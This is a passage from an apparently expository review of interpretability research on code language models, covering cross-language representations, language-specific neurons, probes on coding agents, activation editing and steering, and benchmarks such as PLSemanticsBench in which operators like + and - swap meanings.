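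In the first half of the layers, no group of words had a noticeable probability. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords rose sharply above that of the correct token, then fell as the correct token became more likely. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, for example, `until` and `through` appeared at the position of `..`, Rust's symbol for a range. Neither word is a keyword in Java or Rust. The model apparently represented the idea of a range before the symbol itself.

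Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the models' concept space is closer to English than to any programming language. This is partly because a dictionary contains far more words than any list of keywords, and keywords such as `while` and `return` are themselves English. The logit lens can also represent a state only as tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a state that encodes a range in no particular language would still appear as the nearest word, which is likely to be English.

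### Shared meaning alongside the language's identity

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) compared activations for the same function written in different languages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A probe trained to predict each token's grammatical role performed worst within the same ranges. The researchers call these "concept layers", where the model represents a program's logic and drops much of the syntax.

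*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) shows that high similarity can be misleading. In CodeLlama-7B, even randomly paired programs had an average similarity of 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the layer, because all the vectors share a large component. Suppose this component is (10, 10), and two programs add (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to it. The resulting vectors, (11, 9) and (9, 11), have a similarity of 0.98, although the parts that distinguish the programs point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average vector removes the problem.

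Program length also distorted the comparison. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one model, the correlation between a language's average program length and its similarity to English descriptions reached 0.96. Diera and colleagues therefore subtracted the average and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters when comparing similarity.

The study covered StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using 7,735 correct solutions to contest problems in 11 languages. After the corrections, solutions to the same problem in different languages were still more alike than solutions to different problems. In the two larger models, a linear probe for a problem's topics worked best slightly past the middle layer. Another probe identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of all three models.

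The models therefore represent a program's meaning without discarding its language. This fits the formula of Christensen and colleagues, in which function and language contribute separately to the same state. But it doesn't establish that the shared part is an algorithm, because solutions to a contest problem have to print the same text, and similar wording may account for some of the similarity.

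Diera and colleagues also looked for a pivot, a language that could serve as a common intermediate for the others. They rotated the activations for two languages into the space of a third, then ranked 100 candidates by their closeness to a given program. The score is the average of 1/rank for the candidate that solves the same problem, and random ordering would score about 0.05. For translation between programming languages, every pivot scored between 0.19 and 0.22, so no language was clearly central. For matching English descriptions to code, Ruby (0.14) and Python (0.12) worked best, and Rust (0.08) worst. The researchers stress that their test imposes the pivot, so a good score does not mean that the model itself translates through Ruby.

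### Neurons for one language and for all of them

A neuron here is a single unit in the small network inside each layer. To find neurons tied to a language, Kargaran and colleagues measured how often each one was active on English text and on code in 11 programming languages. They converted each neuron's rates into shares p that add up to 1, computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, and treated neurons with low entropy as language-specific. A neuron active only on Go has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on all 12 languages has the maximum, about 2.5.

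Most of these neurons were in the lowest five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model prepares its output. In Llama 3.1, switching off a language's neurons usually made the model worse at predicting that language and had little effect on others. The method did not work well for Java and C#, whose representations closely match those of other languages. In CodeLlama, it found clearly separate neurons only for English.

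When Yin and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 and measured the programs the model wrote, the effects did not match the neurons' labels. Switching off the "Python" neurons reduced the success rate by 8% in Python and by 36% in JavaScript. Switching off the "Java" neurons slightly improved the success rate in Java. A neuron can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers instead ranked neurons by |a| × |∂L/∂a|, where a is the neuron's activation and L is the penalty for wrong predictions. The second factor measures how much a small change in a would change L.

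This worked much better for some languages than for others. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in three attempts.

| Neurons switched off | Number | C++ | Python | Go | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 47.6 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Go | 315 | 38.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| C++ | 2,290 | 6.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Python | 4,656 | 29.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
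| Shared by all languages | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12,087 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

Some machinery is clearly specific to one language, since removing 315 neurons can nearly disable Go without much effect on Python. The shared neurons are harder to interpret. Removing them makes the model fail completely, which Yin and colleagues take as confirmation that these neurons encode universal programming constructs. But the model would also fail if it needed those neurons to write any text, and removing the same number of random neurons was already very damaging. Testing the model on ordinary English after removing the shared neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

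Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that models represent several features with the same neurons, so a neuron that looks shared across languages may serve unrelated purposes in each.

### Relations that older models seemed to miss

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024), Anand, Verma and colleagues reported a serious gap in what models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters learn about code. They ran the models on 3,000 Python functions and treated each attention weight above 0.05 as a link between two tokens. They compared these links with the program's grammar and with the flow of values between variables. Earlier studies had used a threshold of 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of the weights and favoured attention heads that attend to the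 next token.

Even in the best heads, attention covered only 30% to 40% of the grammatical relations and about half of the data-flow relations. Links between syntactic tokens and identifiers were especially rare. In one example, the keyword `if` attended to the operator `is` but not to the variable being tested. The activations had a similar gap. In a program's syntax tree, the distance between `if` and `x` is 2 for `if x:` and 3 for `if x == y:`. When the researchers grouped activations by this distance for keywords and identifiers, GraphCodeBERT, one of the better models, was 79% accurate at a distance of 2 but only 49% at 6.

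Anand and colleagues concluded that the models could not work out which path a program would take, and that this might be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Later evidence contradicts this broad conclusion. The heads that North and colleagues found connect type tokens to variable names, a kind of relation the models supposedly lacked. Wu and colleagues' small transformer followed chains of assignments almost perfectly, so the architecture does not prevent a model from tracking variables.

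None of the newer studies described here repeated the original measurements on recent models, so the specific gaps may be real. But their importance is doubtful, because the larger models in the 2024 study encoded fewer relations while writing better code. Anand and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. The result could equally mean that attention links and syntax-tree distances are poor measures of what a model uses, since information can also reach a token indirectly, through several layers.

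### Code that an agent has not yet written

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied real repositories instead of short snippets. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, tried to fix software problems from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the edit had broken anything. They then trained linear probes to predict these results from the models' activations, and tested them on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

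Probe performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes for detecting whether the current program passed all its tests reached 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. When probes for full or partial correctness were trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they still scored 0.63 to 0.78.

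The researchers also trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro as the prediction distance grew to 25 steps. Beyond that, the AUC levelled off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead the probes can predict, and suggest that agents represent programs they have not yet written.

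A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect how well a run is going. Runs have a median of two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. Runs on easy problems are also more likely to succeed, and a model could represent that a problem looks easy without representing a particular solution. To show that an agent represents future code, a probe would have to predict something specific about that code, such as whether the agent will write a loop or a recursion.

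### When the probe does the work

Testing a probe in another language partly answers the objection that the probe computes the property itself, since one that worked out types from Java's syntax alone should fail on Python. Control tasks address the objection more generally. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang train a second probe of the same design on random labels and define

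selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In earlier research, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property.

The way random labels are assigned affects what a control can reveal. Hewitt and Liang give each distinct word one fixed random label, so a powerful probe can memorise the labels and score well when the same words return in the test. Gorgone and Carcassi draw the labels afresh, and Silva and colleagues shuffle them. No probe, however powerful, can predict such labels on new examples, so these two controls can reveal errors in the test procedure but little about how much the probe itself computed.

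Controls that give each word a fixed label have a weakness too. Activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, so they may help a probe learn any label tied to that word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on such a control, although other tests suggested it was the most selective type.

A probe can also exploit something trivial that accompanies the property. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.6% to 99.7% at every layer of a Qwen model for 24 syntax concepts that have their own keywords, but recognising the keyword would be enough to identify the concept. Position in the text is another possible cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning outside programming, uses a control that shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe cannot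 beat it using position alone. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this control. The same test would be useful for coding agents, because their programs usually start out broken and a probe could score above chance just by detecting how far a run has got.

### Answers that a model cannot yet use

None of these controls can show whether the model uses what a probe finds. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, address this by comparing a probe with the model's own later layers. They gave 16 models 24,300 short Python programs whose output was always a single digit. At every layer, they read the activation at the end of the prompt in two ways:

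1. A linear probe tries to identify the correct digit.
2. The researchers copy the activation into a second run, whose prompt contains the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. They subtract the scores that the second prompt produces without the copied activation, so its own preference for certain digits does not count.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both methods found the right answer, the probe found it an average of 10.7 layers earlier, or 38% of the model's depth. Across all 16 models, the gap was 24% to 42% of the depth. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". Its exact length depends on how it is defined. It ends only when both methods are right at the same layer, so its length cannot be negative. Removing the code also makes the test strict, because an activation that is useless on its own might still help a model that has access to the program.

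Other experiments suggest that the gap is real. For some programs, the probe found the answer but the second method never found it at the same layer. When the researchers inserted the early activation into the last few layers, the model gave the right answer for 22% to 38% of these programs, depending on the type of task. In those cases, the early activation held the answer in a form the last layers could use, but normal processing had not carried it there.

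The gap also helps explain why the form of a program matters. The researchers compared loops with unrolled versions, which write out every repetition as a separate statement. The probe could detect the answer at about the same depth in both, but the model more often failed to make it usable in the unrolled version. In 70 cases where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got the unrolled program wrong, copying the output of the small networks in two late layers from its run on the matching loop corrected 13 answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none.

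These results resemble what the expression-gap view describes, but the models were predicting the result of a program written in a familiar language, not writing programs in an unfamiliar one.

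## Editing what a model is about to write

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, an experimenter can change the activations and then check what the model writes.

A strong enough edit in any direction disrupts a model, and even random noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers therefore also test random vectors of the same size and edits towards the wrong target.

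### Writing a program without the description

Before editing anything, Christensen and colleagues tested where models keep the description of a task. Each of their prompts starts with a description, such as a request for a Haskell function that returns the sum of a number's digits. It finishes with formatting instructions that are the same for every task. The test has four steps:

1. The model processes the whole prompt and stores keys and values for every token.
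2. The researchers block attention to the words that specify the task. General words such as "Write a function" can stay visible.
3. The model writes a program without any reasoning text, always picking the most probable token. It has to rely on what it stored at the shared ending while the description was still visible.
4. The researchers run the program on six inputs, and it passes only if all six outputs are right.

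They screened 26 models on 31 tasks in each of ten languages, 310 problems in all. The languages were Python, JavaScript, C, C++, Ruby, Java, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell. The tasks ranged from digit sums to counting the ways to write a number as a sum of distinct Fibonacci numbers. They invented three of the tasks so that a model could not solve the whole set from memory. One of these, "trelk", reads a number's digits from left to right and switches between two rules at every zero.

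More capable coding models tended to be better at writing programs without the description. Training models to follow instructions seems to help, since versions with only pretraining lost more of their ability. But the two kinds of model needed different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

The models mostly store information about the computation at the ending. In a follow-up with Gemma-4-31B, the researchers asked for a digit sum in Python and added up to ten further instructions about things like variable names, comments and whether to use a loop or recursion. The more instructions they added, the longer the ending had to be for the model to write a valid program from it. The model was most likely to lose instructions that had little bearing on the computation. It followed all of them when the description stayed visible, so it normally rereads such details when it needs them.

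### One edit, step by step

The researchers edit a state Z, which consists of the keys and values at the shared ending. They approximate Z as a common part plus separate contributions from function, language and strategy, written Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F + Z_L + Z_S.

The paper's illustration is an edit that turns a digit sum into a digit product in Python. Z contains a great many numbers, and the edit treats each of them in the same way. Suppose that one of them has these average values in prompts for three other languages (the figures are invented):

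| Language | Digit sum | Digit product | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Rust | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Haskell | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The average difference is 3.0, so if the number is 0.5 in the Python prompt for a digit sum, the edit changes it to 3.5. The values differ a lot between languages, but subtracting within a row cancels each language's own contribution. If the differences in the last column had varied widely, the average would not have suited any language, and the edit would probably have failed.

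The researchers then block the model's attention to the words that ask for a sum, so that the prompt does not contradict the edit, and let the model write the program. They edit the state only once, before the program's first token. Language edits work the same way, using differences between two languages averaged over functions.

Qwen3.6-27B requires an extra step because some of its layers are recurrent. These layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. Blocking attention does not remove the description from this summary, so the researchers also edit the summary.

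### Changing, installing and combining

Christensen and colleagues ran three main tests on the two largest Gemma 4 models in their screen and on Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows what each test would involve for a digit product in Java.

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the edit supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change | Digit sum, Java | The difference between product and sum |
| Install | Java, but no function | The product |
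| Combine | Neither function nor language | The product and Java, as two edits added together |

The combined test is the most demanding because the prompt contains nothing about the task. Each test had 36 trials, or 72 if it involved strategy. The controls included random edits of the same size, edits towards a wrong value, and edits computed after shuffling the labels.

The researchers plot the success rates but don't give the exact figures. They describe the edits as largely successful in these models, including the combination of function and language. Even exact figures would leave the true rates uncertain, because there were so few trials. For example, 30 successes in 36 trials would be compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 92%.

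Combining all three factors was much harder than combining two, and strategy seems to be the reason. Strategy edits worked better when the researchers computed them in the same language and task as the prompt they were editing. Averaging over other languages removes language-specific information, so part of the strategy state must be language-specific.

Some of the resulting programs show this directly. In one trial, the researchers took the state for "iteration" from a Haskell digit sum, which goes through the digits while keeping a running total, and added it to a Java prompt for the sum of squared digits. Instead of iterating, the Java method that Gemma-4-31B wrote calls itself and passes the total along, as a Haskell programmer might write it. When the researchers asked for iteration in words, the model wrote an ordinary `while` loop. The edit had therefore brought some of Haskell's style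 with it.

The evidence for a shared representation of functions is better, but it covers a narrow range. All the main tests used four functions: the digit sum, the digit product, the sum of squared digits and the number of even digits. The models could already write all of these without seeing the description. The programs are also very similar, since each goes through the digits of one number and combines them into a result. Turning a sum into a product may only require changing `+` to `*` and the starting value from 0 to 1. These results do not show that a model could exchange a search for a sort in the same way.

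### Wording and the choice of model

In the main tests, the prompts that supplied an edit described the task in the same words as the prompt that received the edit, so the edit might have carried over a particular sentence rather than a function. Christensen and colleagues checked this in an appendix by varying the wording in four ways. In the strictest version, they averaged the edit over three wordings and applied it to a prompt with a fourth.

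The edits still mostly worked, but less often. The drop was largest for edits computed only in the recipient's own language, and averaging over several languages or wordings reduced it. The state therefore includes some trace of the wording as well as the function.

The choice of models is a more serious limit, because the researchers picked those that did best without the description. When they repeated the tests on Mistral-Small-3.2, edits at the shared ending largely failed. The edit could not override the description when it was visible, and the model's coding ability collapsed when the description was blocked.

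The researchers argue that Mistral may keep a reusable representation elsewhere, as the full-attention model in their artificial process may have done. They also tried adding edits at every token the model wrote, and conclude that different models need edits in different places. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the shared-concept view hard to refute, because one can always blame a failed edit on the wrong location. The positive results show that some capable models have reusable states for these functions, but not how common such states are.

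### Operations that apply to other functions

A harder test is whether a model represents an operation such as squaring in a form it can apply to different functions. The researchers used five ways of combining digits (sum, product, maximum, minimum and alternating sum) and four modifiers. The digits of 472, for example, sum to 13. Squaring each digit first gives 69, squaring the sum gives 169, adding one to the sum gives 14 and doubling the sum gives 26.

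They computed each modifier from prompts that differed from the edited prompt in base function, language and wording. For example, they could add a "doubling" edit to a prompt for a maximum without having used any prompt for a doubled maximum. This avoids the objection about shared wording.

The test also included RWKV-7, a recurrent model with 13 billion parameters. It has no stored keys and values to look back at, so it must keep everything in a running state. Each model had 160 cases:

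| Model | Correct programs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

None of the controls, including random edits and wrong modifiers, produced a correct program. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 visibly contained the modifier but applied it incorrectly, so the edit nearly always had some effect of the right kind. This looks like the pattern in the expression-gap view, where a model has the right idea but writes the wrong code, although the languages here were familiar.

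The 160 cases cover fewer distinct functions than the design suggests. When a function takes the product, maximum or minimum of digits, squaring each digit first gives the same answer as squaring the result, so the tests cannot distinguish the two modifiers. Gemma-4-31B's low score is hard to explain, since the researchers selected it for doing well without the description. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand how these states are organised.

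Varying the strength of an edit suggests that the additive formula holds only approximately. When the researchers gradually moved Gemma-4-31B's state from one function's to another's, the programs it wrote switched abruptly from the first function to the second, and more of them were invalid near the switch. A squaring edit computed only from the digit sum also worked on products and maxima, but within a limited range of strengths. If the state were a simple sum everywhere, the full-strength edit should have worked best.

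### A state taken from one example

The edits so far came from English descriptions. Christensen and colleagues also asked whether a model forms a reusable state after reading one program. They showed the model a function in one language, followed by an instruction to write the same function. They then copied the model's state at that instruction into a prompt with no example, and named a different target language only afterwards. The model had therefore formed the state before the target language was named.

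The four functions have invented names. "Thulep" is the largest digit minus the smallest, and "vantril" counts the distinct digits. The other two are less natural. "Kanex" adds one to every digit before summing, so 472 gives 16, and "faromin" does the same but includes each distinct digit only once.

Ten languages give 90 ordered pairs of different languages, or 360 across the four functions. For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers transplanted a state only if the model could already write the target program with the example blocked. RWKV-7 has no attention to block, so they required only that it succeed normally.

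| Model | Usable pairs, out of 360 | Correct after transplant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 (100%) |

Without a transplanted state, or with random noise in its place, the models never wrote the right function. But the percentages exclude cases where the model could not form a usable state. In Qwen, only 13 of the 90 pairs for faromin passed the first step.

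Averaging the states from several languages gives a better idea of what they have in common. For thulep and vantril, the average state worked in 76 of 80 cases across the four models. For kanex, it failed in all ten languages in Gemma-4-31B, which wrote an ordinary digit sum each time. States from single examples had worked in 42 of 50 cases. If every language's state had encoded "add one to each digit" in the same way, averaging would have preserved it. Gemma apparently represented the familiar digit sum similarly across languages, but stored the unfamiliar step differently in each or too weakly to survive averaging. The other three models did much better with averaged kanex states, so this may be peculiar to Gemma.

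A transplanted state could also contain a copy of the example, which the model then translates. To test this, the researchers asked each model for a program in the example's own language in 40 cases and counted exact copies. With the example visible, every model copied it at least 35 times. With the example blocked, the Gemma models wrote 31 and 30 correct programs, and one of them was an exact copy. Qwen wrote 18 correct programs and no copies. The results with transplanted states were almost the same.

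By contrast, RWKV-7 wrote 40 correct programs from a transplanted state, and 35 of them were exact copies of an example that was not in the prompt. Its state evidently preserves the text of a short program, so it could have translated that text when it wrote the functions in other languages. Its perfect score on that task is therefore weak evidence for an abstraction.

Gemma and Qwen produced no copies, so they did not keep a reliable record of the example's exact text. This is weaker evidence about how much of its form they kept, since renaming one variable is enough to make two programs differ. Christensen and colleagues also argue that the model has to compress the example because it is longer than the ending that stores it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because identifying one of Gemma's 262,000 tokens takes only about 18 bits, and the keys and values at a single position contain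 far more.

### Steering the choice of language and library

A simpler edit, usually called activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations at one or a few layers, without blocking any part of the prompt. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, applied it to CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested one pair of languages, Python and C++, and four pairs of libraries. One library pair was NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, and CuPy, its less common counterpart for graphics processors.

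For each pair of options, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts that asked for one option, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference at every token. They used half of the prompts to choose the best layer and the other half to test it.

When a prompt named no language or library, the models nearly always chose the common option, such as Python or NumPy. Steering changed these choices substantially in all three models, and in CodeGemma it often determined them almost completely. It sometimes overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. It worked less well for rarer targets such as CuPy and Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. Stronger steering vectors gave more control, but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete.

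These results support the idea that a model represents the choice of language partly separately from the rest of the task. They do not show that the program still does the same thing when the language changes, because Rahman and colleagues had another model label the language or library and did not test whether the programs worked. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) has a similar gap. It asked a model to restate a Python program, steered the model to write JavaScript instead, and had GPT-4o rate the translation from 1 to 5. Christensen and colleagues' language edits are better evidence on this point because the resulting program had to pass tests.

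The weaker effect on rare libraries has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent the choice of CuPy less distinctly than the choice of NumPy, or it may represent the choice well but know too little about CuPy to write the code.

### Correcting type predictions

Steering can also reveal an ability that a model fails to use. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on filling in a missing type annotation, such as `str` in `def is_palindrome(s: str)`, in real Python and TypeScript files.

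Lucchetti and Guha started from files for which the model predicted the right type. They then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations until the prediction was wrong. None of these changes affects how the program behaves. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations before and after the changes, measured just before the model writes the type. They added it at five adjacent layers while the model processed altered programs that had not been used to compute the vector.

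Since the model had got every test case wrong, accuracy without steering was zero. In TypeScript, steering at the best layers corrected 50% to 60% of the predictions in programs with all kinds of changes, and up to 80% when only types were renamed. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less. No type was the right answer more than four times in a test set of 100, so the vector must have made the model better at using information about each program, rather than supplying one common answer.

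Vectors from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as vectors from Python did, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions each vector corrected in StarCoderBase-1B, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024).

| Change to the program | Python: random vector | Python: TypeScript vector | Python: Python vector | TypeScript: random vector | TypeScript: Python vector | TypeScript: TypeScript vector |
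| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types renamed | 10 | 85 | 90 | 11 | 77 | 75 |
| Annotations removed | 20 | 38 | 48 | 31 | 36 | 41 |
| Variables renamed | 17 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 20 | 29 |
| All changes | 16 | 27 | 36 | 11 | 34 | 51 |

The transfer is impressive for renamed types. For renamed variables, steering hardly improved on a random vector, and the Python vector did worse than a random one on TypeScript. Python and TypeScript also have similar type annotations, which are optional and follow a colon, so the result may not extend to languages that handle types very differently.

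The 2025 version also found that steering was less effective when the model's wrong answer was a valid type but vaguer than the original, such as `dict` instead of `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and change, the correlation between the share of such cases and steering accuracy was −0.69.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust way of predicting types, but that unfamiliar names fail to activate it. However, most of the models had seen the original files in training, including the originals of the test programs. The vector might therefore help a model recall the annotation from the original file despite the new names, rather than work out the type from the code.

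## Familiar code with changed rules or altered form

Renaming variables, which misled Lucchetti and Guha's models, also works as a purely behavioural test. Such tests either keep the program and change the rules of the language, so that familiar code has a new meaning, or rewrite the program while preserving its behaviour. A model could pass one kind and fail the other, for instance by ignoring misleading variable names but still adding when the rules define `+` as subtraction.

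### A program in which + means subtraction

Thimmaiah and colleagues call their test of changed rules PLSemanticsBench. Its small C-like language has whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. Each prompt contains the grammar, the complete rules for running a program, a worked example and the program itself. In the swapped version, `+` and `-` exchange meanings, as do `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `==` and `!=`, and a few other pairs. Here is an invented example:

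```c
int n;
int t;
n = 3;
t = 10;
while (n > 5) {
    t = (t + n);
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

Under the ordinary rules, 3 > 5 is false, so the loop never runs and the program ends with n = 3 and t = 10. The swapped rules give a different result:

1. `n > 5` now means "n is less than 5". This is true of 3, so the loop starts.
2. `t + n` means 10 − 3, so t becomes 7. `n - 1` means 3 + 1, so n becomes 4.
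3. Since 4 is less than 5, the loop runs again. Now t becomes 7 − 4 = 3 and n becomes 5.
4. Since 5 is not less than 5, the program ends with n = 5 and t = 3.

A model that follows the new meanings of `>` and `-` but still adds at `+` would get t = 17.

The other version uses unfamiliar letters, so `t + n` might become `t ★ n`, with ★ meaning addition.

The researchers used 162 short programs adapted by hand from coding problems (median length 19 lines), 165 contest solutions that a model had translated into the language (106 lines), and 165 randomly generated programs (794 lines). In three separate tasks, models had to give the final value of every variable, list the rules that a short piece of code uses, and write out the whole run with the rule and the variables' values at each step.

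Misreading the notation is unlikely to explain the failures. In a preliminary test, most models matched the formal rules, including the changed ones, to English descriptions almost perfectly.

### Results by model

The table shows the percentage of short programs for which selected models gave the right final values. The first two are older models that the researchers prompted to reason step by step, and the others reason this way by default.

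| Model | Ordinary rules | New symbols | Swapped operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues report in summary that accuracy of up to 90% fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed or the programs became more complex. Individual models varied much more. With swapped operators, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 92 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24% to 65% under the ordinary rules, but with swapped operators the model got 6% without reasoning and 3% with it. Scores this low are about what a model would get by ignoring the new rules.

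Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with longer programs. On the translated ones, it scored 94% under the ordinary rules and 87% with swapped operators. On the generated ones, it scored 69% and 39%. Part of this decline may just be small errors adding up. The median short program makes 9 assignments when it runs, and the median generated one makes 86. A model that got one assignment in a hundred wrong would get all 9 right 91% of the time, but all 86 right only 42% of the time.

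The swap had less effect on listing the rules. QwQ's score on this task fell only from 49% to 44%, probably because a model can find the rule for `+` by looking for the symbol, without doing the calculation.

Only four of the eleven models ever wrote out a whole run correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score, 35%, with changed rules and scored 32% with the ordinary ones, so the new meanings were not the problem. The scoring is very strict, so a low score is only weak evidence that a model cannot follow rules for long. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a run of 20 steps, the median for the short programs, only 36% of the time.

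### Separating habit from understanding

Tasks with swapped operators test whether a model can both apply a stated rule and suppress a strong association. People also find this suppression hard. In the Stroop test, they take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is blue rather than red.

Invented symbols help to separate the two abilities because they have no old meaning to suppress. The drop in accuracy from ordinary rules to new symbols measures the effect of unfamiliarity, and the further drop to swapped operators roughly measures the effect of habit. These drops were 5 and 32 points for o3-mini and 18 and 74 for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, so most of the loss in both models was due to habit. Both could usually subtract when an unfamiliar sign stood for subtraction, so their ability to subtract does not depend on the minus sign. GPT-4o-mini lost more to unfamiliarity (38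 points) than to habit (24), but after the first drop it had little more than 24 points left to lose.

The new symbols differ from the swap in two other ways that could affect accuracy. They also replace keywords such as `while`, which the swap leaves alone, and each unfamiliar letter can take several tokens, which lengthens the prompt. When Thimmaiah and colleagues retested GPT-4o-mini on the short programs with single-token symbols, its accuracy stayed low, so longer prompts were not the main cause on those programs. They did not repeat this check on the generated programs, where the new symbols raised the median length from about 9,000 tokens to 19,000.

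QwQ's results are further evidence that a low score need not mean a missing ability. QwQ was given the rules in two formal notations. On the same programs with swapped operators, it scored 7% with the notation used for the table and 71% with the other. It could evidently reassign the operators, but whether it did depended on the notation.

A model can also avoid the difficulty by translating the program into ordinary C in its reasoning text, replacing each `+` with `-`. A high score would then show that the model can reliably reassign symbols, but not that it can reason with an unfamiliar operation, since subtraction is familiar.

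*Code over Words* (2026) calls the failure "semantic inertia" and treats it as a tendency that training can weaken. Its method trains a model on pairs of examples with identical grids but contradictory rules, so the model cannot rely on the grid's appearance. The model writes the current rules as a Python program, which a conventional planner uses to choose actions.

PLSemanticsBench has no human baseline, so it does not show whether a loss of 20 or 30 points is large by human standards. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored near the maximum on the short programs, so only the longer programs are likely to be informative for models from late 2026.

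### Judging whether a program is valid

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a task with a very short answer, because long calculations give a model many chances to make mistakes. The model is given the rules and a program, and must decide whether the program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, name the rule that makes it fail. The researchers made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable.

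The tests used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the short programs, swapped operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points, and new symbols lowered it by a median of 32. In PLSemanticsBench, swapped operators lowered accuracy more than new symbols did.

The design of the task probably explains the reversal. The swap mainly disguises one of the six kinds of program. When `*` and `/` exchange meanings, a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, which is harmless in ordinary C. The other four faults look the same. A model that missed every division by zero and made no other mistakes would lose 16.7 points, and the three strongest models lost 18 to 27. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. The models may therefore be failing almost completely in the cases where the swap matters, even though their average loss is moderate.

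The new symbols disguise far more of the program, including `break` and `continue`, but they hurt two of the three strongest models less than the swap did. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost at most 10 points, as did Ministral 3 14B when it reasoned step by step, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lost 27 to 29.

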